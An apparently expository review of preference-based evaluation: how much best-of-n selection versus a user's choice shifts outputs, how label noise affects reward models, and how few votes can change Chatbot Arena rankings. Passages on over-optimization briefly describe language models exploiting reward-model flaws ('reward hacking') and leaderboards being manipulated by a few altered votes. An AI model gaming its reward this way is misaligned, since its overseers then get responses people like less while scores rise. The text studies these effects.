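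OpenAI used this kind of selection with WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of 64 answers beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI suggests that browsing many more websites may have helped the best-of-64 approach. Reinforcement learning can shift outputs further. In settings such as summarization, it typically shifted them by about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Matching that shift would require choosing the best of about 60,000 responses.

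Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula gives an upper limit. It is nearly exact when every response is improbable, as with long texts. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula overstates the figure for the best of 64 by at most 0.008 nat. But if a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, choosing the best of 64 shifts the outputs by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nat. For short answers, the software's share can therefore be much smaller than 3.2 nats.

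The user's share also depends on what the user wants. If the user's taste matches the score exactly, choosing between the two proposals without error produces the best of 128 responses. The total shift is then 3.9 nats, of which the user adds 0.69 nat, or 18%. With 84% accuracy, the user adds 0.41 nat, or 12%. The contribution is larger here because the user is selecting for even higher scores, where responses are already rare.

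The user's choice improves quality most in the case where the shift is smallest. Two responses that are each the best of 64 have similar scores, so a user whose preferences match the model's scores gains only about 0.25*s* from choosing between them, even without errors. A user who cares about a quality the score doesn't measure can still gain the full 0.56*s*, or 0.46*s* at 73% agreement, if the proposals vary as much in that quality as unselected responses do.

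By the same measure, the model's selection raises the quality it scores by about 2.3*s*. If both qualities matter equally, the user at 73% agreement contributes about a sixth of the total improvement, compared with 2% to 4% of the total shift.

### Whether the person decides little

The user can't choose a response that the software has filtered out. If the score favours long answers, both proposals will probably be long, and someone who wants a short one can't get it by choosing between them. But the difference between 3.2 nats for the software and 0.08 for the user is not enough to conclude that the software makes nearly all of the decision.

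But neither bits nor nats measure how much a choice matters. Suppose a user chooses between two proposals, a letter accepting a job and a letter declining it. The choice determines whether the user takes the job, yet it carries at most 1 bit, the same limit as a choice between two greetings for the letter. Expected quality reflects the difference because *s* is much larger for the choice about the job.

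A choice can also set off a long series of actions. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* concludes that there is no upper limit to how far one extra bit of information can help someone steer an outcome. For example, a password is a small amount of information, but knowing it gives access to everything it protects. The essay adds that this works only if the world is already set up for it. An AI agent meets this condition if it has prepared two complete plans and will carry out whichever one the user picks.

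Measuring by value instead of bits has problems too. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a case in which nearly all of the expected benefit comes from avoiding the worst outcome. Avoiding it is guaranteed, so choosing well among the other outcomes earns no credit. A user who picks the better of two good proposals could get almost no credit on such a scale because a third option would have been a disaster.

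More selection by the model isn't always an improvement. As Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries more strongly against their reward model, people liked them more at first and then less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. OpenAI also notes that "not all nats are equal", since picking the best of several responses gains more per nat than reinforcement learning when the shift is small.

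The comparison of 3.2 with 0.08 also leaves out the selection the user makes by writing the prompt. If one request in 1,000 asks for a dinner recipe, then asking for one shifts the outputs by ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats relative to responses to all requests. That is more than twice the model's 3.2 nats, which come from selecting the best of 64 responses to that one request.

Users who can reject both responses have far more influence than users who must accept one of them. Someone who keeps asking until a response is in the top tenth by their own standard shifts the outputs by ln 10 = 2.3 nats, about 12 times as much as an error-free choice between two responses. This takes ten responses on average, and errors in judging them would reduce the shift.

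## Effects of unreliable judgments on reward models and model rankings

Random errors in individual comparisons do limited damage when a developer pools thousands of comparisons. In one experiment, swapping a tenth of the training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But noisy labels can still make a language model worse when developers optimize it heavily against the reward model. Rankings can also be very close at the top. In Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first.

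### Random errors in training labels

Suppose a share *p* of raters choose response A, and someone then swaps a random share ε of the labels. The share of labels for A becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(*p* − 1/2)

Swapping a fraction ε of the labels at random brings the split closer to even, but most labels still favor response A as long as ε is below one half. If 84% of raters choose A, swapping 10% of the labels leaves A with 77%. A reward model with enough training data would still score A higher, by a smaller margin, but it would need more data to do so. On close pairs, identifying the preferred response takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% swapped and four times as many with 25%.

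*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes such an experiment on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The researchers swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained two reward models, one based on DeBERTa and one on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive, and halved when they swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

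The reward model's individual choices changed more than its accuracy did. With 10% of labels swapped, 11% of preferences flipped. If the 11% is the share of test pairs on which the model changed its choice, about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

When half the labels are swapped at random, they contain no information about which response is better. The scores of a reward model trained on such labels still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 after training on clean labels. Random errors can therefore cause a reward model to systematically give higher scores to long responses.

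*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of them were random and 75.7% when half were. With a quarter of the labels random, accuracy fell by about 8 points on reasoning but only 1 point on safety.

These results fit OpenAI's experience with Reddit summaries, where leaving out the labelers' less reliable choices made the reward model worse. Removing noisy labels also removes the information they contain.

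### Label noise and over-optimization

When a language model is trained too hard against a reward model, its reward scores keep rising but people start to like its responses less, as happened with OpenAI's summaries. Researchers call this over-optimization. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) studied whether inconsistent raters contribute to it in *AlpacaFarm*.

They started with LLaMA 7B, an early open model that they had trained to follow instructions. For 10,000 instructions, they collected preferences between two of its responses from three sources:

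- Sixteen crowdworkers, who had each agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time in a qualifying test.
- A simulated pool of 13 raters, made from three OpenAI models with various prompts. The researchers flipped 25% of the pool's choices at random.
- A single GPT-4 prompt, set to answer as consistently as possible.

For each source, they trained a reward model and optimized responses against it in three ways, including reinforcement learning and picking the highest-scored of up to 1,024 responses. The same kind of rater then compared the results with responses from an older OpenAI model, although the simulated pool judged these without random flips. With crowdworkers and the simulated pool, responses got better and then worse as reward scores rose. With the single GPT-4 prompt, they kept getting better.

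The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% and 66%), but it was much more consistent. Its choices differed from the majority of three of its other answers 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the crowdworkers and 43% for the simulated pool with flips.

Dubois and colleagues hypothesize that human over-optimization is partly due to this inconsistency. In a further simulation, the random flips caused most of the effect. When they used the 13 raters without flips, responses kept improving. Of the flip rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that produced over-optimization, while 17.5% did not.

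Judging by their numbers, random error does not seem to fully explain why the crowdworkers' labels led to over-optimization. If all pairs are equally hard, flipping about 12% of the simulated pool's choices would make it as inconsistent as the crowdworkers, but the simulation needed more noise than that to produce over-optimization. (The same calculation correctly gives 43% inconsistency for a flip rate of 25%.)

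The crowdworkers' shared tastes may have contributed. They preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and a reward model can exaggerate such a preference. Picking the response that the reward model scored highest out of 16 raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

GPT-4 both provided the labels and judged the final responses, so the experiment could not detect responses that GPT-4 liked more but people liked less. In a separate test, people compared several trained models with the older OpenAI model. The win rate was 44% before training on either GPT-4's or the noisy pool's labels, 50% after training on GPT-4's consistent labels, and 43% after training on the noisy pool's simulated labels. A model trained on the crowdworkers' labels won 55% of the time.

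Later work supports parts of this account but does not test whether human inconsistency causes over-optimization. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise lowered the final quality of responses for every training method, as scored by a separate reward model used as the ground truth. Lower final quality does not necessarily mean that the decline began earlier or was steeper. In another experiment, people judged that a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method had improved after 79 training steps but was much worse after 158, even though its reward score kept rising. This confirms that over-optimization happens, but the experiment did not vary how consistent the labels were.

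*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also says that noisy preferences cause "reward hacking", in which a language model exploits flaws in the reward model, but cites other work for this claim. It notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Randomly flipping preference labels imitates this poorly, because it affects obvious pairs as often as difficult ones.

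### Pairs that divide raters

A reward model should give similar scores to two responses when raters are evenly divided between them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 do this, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

One of the models learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. The gap between its scores for two responses averaged 1.57 on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. It averaged 1.34, only 15% less, on pairs where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. On pairs that most raters called ties, the gap averaged 0.86.

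A chatbot trained on these scores would get nearly as much reward for taking a side when people are divided as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could end up serving only one group's preferences, although they did not train a chatbot to test this.

They also tested whether reward models could find the divided pairs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If a method scores each pair by how likely it is to divide raters, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair scores higher than a randomly chosen agreed pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

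Small gaps between ordinary reward models' scores for two responses predicted rater disagreement slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49. Training the models on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not help.

They then trained models that predict a range of opinions for each response. One predicts the average score and how widely raters' scores will vary. Two responses with similar averages and wide variation are likely to divide people. Another predicts how many raters will give each of the five helpfulness scores, and a response counts as divisive if it is likely to get both the lowest and the highest scores.

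The best of these models raised AUROC by about 0.16, to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The improvement is probably real, since each value has a standard error of roughly 0.04. But a model with an AUROC of 0.648 still ranks a pair that raters agreed on above a pair that divided them about 35% of the time.

Predicting a range of opinions barely changed how accurately the models predicted individual choices. On MultiPref, for example, the model that predicts variation was 66.4% accurate, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model was 66.3% accurate.

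### Reading a reward model's test accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model by how often it predicts a rater's choice. If each test pair has one label, some of the apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Suppose the reward model picks the better response, by the majority's standard, on a share *c* of pairs, and each label does so with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, then

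Measured accuracy = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

If the labels pick the better response 84% of the time (*p* = 84%), a perfect reward model scores 84% against them, and one that picks the better response 90% of the time scores 77%. Label errors also shrink the measured differences between reward models, so a true difference of 10 points appears as about 7.

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of 291 strong preferences from people whose choices were not in its training data. The paper describes this accuracy as "approaching" the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences three days later. Self-agreement is not a ceiling on a model's accuracy, so the small gap does not show that there is little room to improve.

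By the earlier formulas, a reward model that always predicted the person's usual choice would be right 74% to 85% of the time, or 81% in the normal model.

The maximum could be higher still, because participants could call a tie the second time. They failed to repeat 12 of 46 strong preferences. If six of those 12 were ties, self-agreement excluding ties would be 85%, and the maximum would be between 85% and 92%. But the 46 repeats came from only ten people, so the true self-agreement rate could also be well below 73.9%.

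The reward model's accuracy was 88.8% on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, which implies about 67% on the rest. Some of the remaining errors may be due to individual tastes that a model cannot learn from other people's choices. No two people judged the same pair, so the data cannot show how many errors have this cause.

High test accuracy also does not show that a reward model has learned to recognize better responses. The features with the most weight in this model were the number of headings and the length of the response. If people choose responses for their headings in both the training and test data, a model that counts headings will score well.

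### How single votes produce stable averages

Each vote affects a model's average less as the number of votes grows. If two models are equally good and voters' errors are independent, each model's share of wins will fall within about 10 percentage points of 50% after 100 votes, and within about 1 point after 10,000, 95% of the time. A lead of 60% to 40% can therefore be distinguished from a tie after about 100 votes, while a lead of 51% to 49% takes about 10,000.

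LLMAdBench shows that such averages can be stable even when each comparison has only one judgment. The study ranked four positions for an advertisement in a chatbot's response, rather than language models, using 258 conversations and 12 annotators. For each conversation, annotators compared every pair of positions, once with the advertisement labeled as sponsored and once without the label.

The researchers measured split-half reliability by correlating the four positions' scores between random halves of the conversations. They adjusted each correlation ρ upwards to 2ρ/(1 + ρ) to estimate the reliability of the full dataset, which has twice as many comparisons as each half.

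For overall preference, the correlations were about 0.95 with the sponsored label and 0.93 without it, before the adjustment raised them to the 0.975 and 0.966 given earlier. By contrast, the best automated judge predicted only 51% to 56% of individual verdicts, which could also be ties.

The reliability was easier to achieve because the test compared only four positions, and annotators clearly disliked one of them, the start of the response. The same 12 annotators also judged both halves of the conversations, so any annotator's unusual taste would affect both sets of scores and make them more alike. Dividing the annotators into two groups would have tested for this effect.

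Split-half reliability would not reveal a bias that all annotators share. Suppose two models are equally good, but voters prefer long answers, so the wordier model gets 55% of the votes. With 100 votes, the margin of error would still allow for a tie. With 10,000 votes, the wordier model would have a clear lead and split-half reliability would be high. Extra votes average out independent errors but not this shared bias, so they make the wrong ranking look more certain.

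### When a few votes decide the top rank

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes that would change a ranking if removed. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of a later version of the same model.

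In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Upsets have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry model because a vote changes the scores in proportion to how unexpected it is. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss affects its score nine times as much as a win.

The research's senior author, Tamara Broderick, said in *Study*, a 2026 MIT News article, that many of the influential votes may have been mistakes, such as misclicks. But a search for the most influential votes will mostly find votes for the lower-ranked model, which look like mistakes even when the voter had a good reason.

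The results do not show that arena votes are unusually unreliable either, because a few results can change first place in any ranking when the top two competitors are almost level. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of NBA teams, which was based on wins and losses rather than votes.

Changing the top model on MT-Bench required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions made this ranking more robust. The top model may also have had a larger lead, since they found that rankings change more easily when scores are close.

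Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, confirmed that a few well-chosen votes can change the leader. Their method did so by removing five of the same Chatbot Arena votes or by reversing three. But changing 30 votes at random had almost no effect on the overall ranking. Even reversing 30 votes chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models.

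A stricter test required one model to overtake another by more than the margin of error. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but the number was still small. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in Chatbot Arena, it meant removing 19 votes instead of two.

Rankings also depend on which models are included. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its votes (6.2% of the total), 28 other models changed rank, some by as many as ten places. Models that are never compared directly are ranked by their results against other models, so removing a common opponent can change their order.

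More votes cannot correct errors in the formula that turns votes into scores. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details that differ. If "decisive" refers to the logarithm of the odds, a predicted win rate of 55% between two versions would correspond to an actual rate of about 57%.

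Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction mostly widens existing gaps, so it would do little to separate two versions with almost equal scores, like the two GPT-4 models that changed places.
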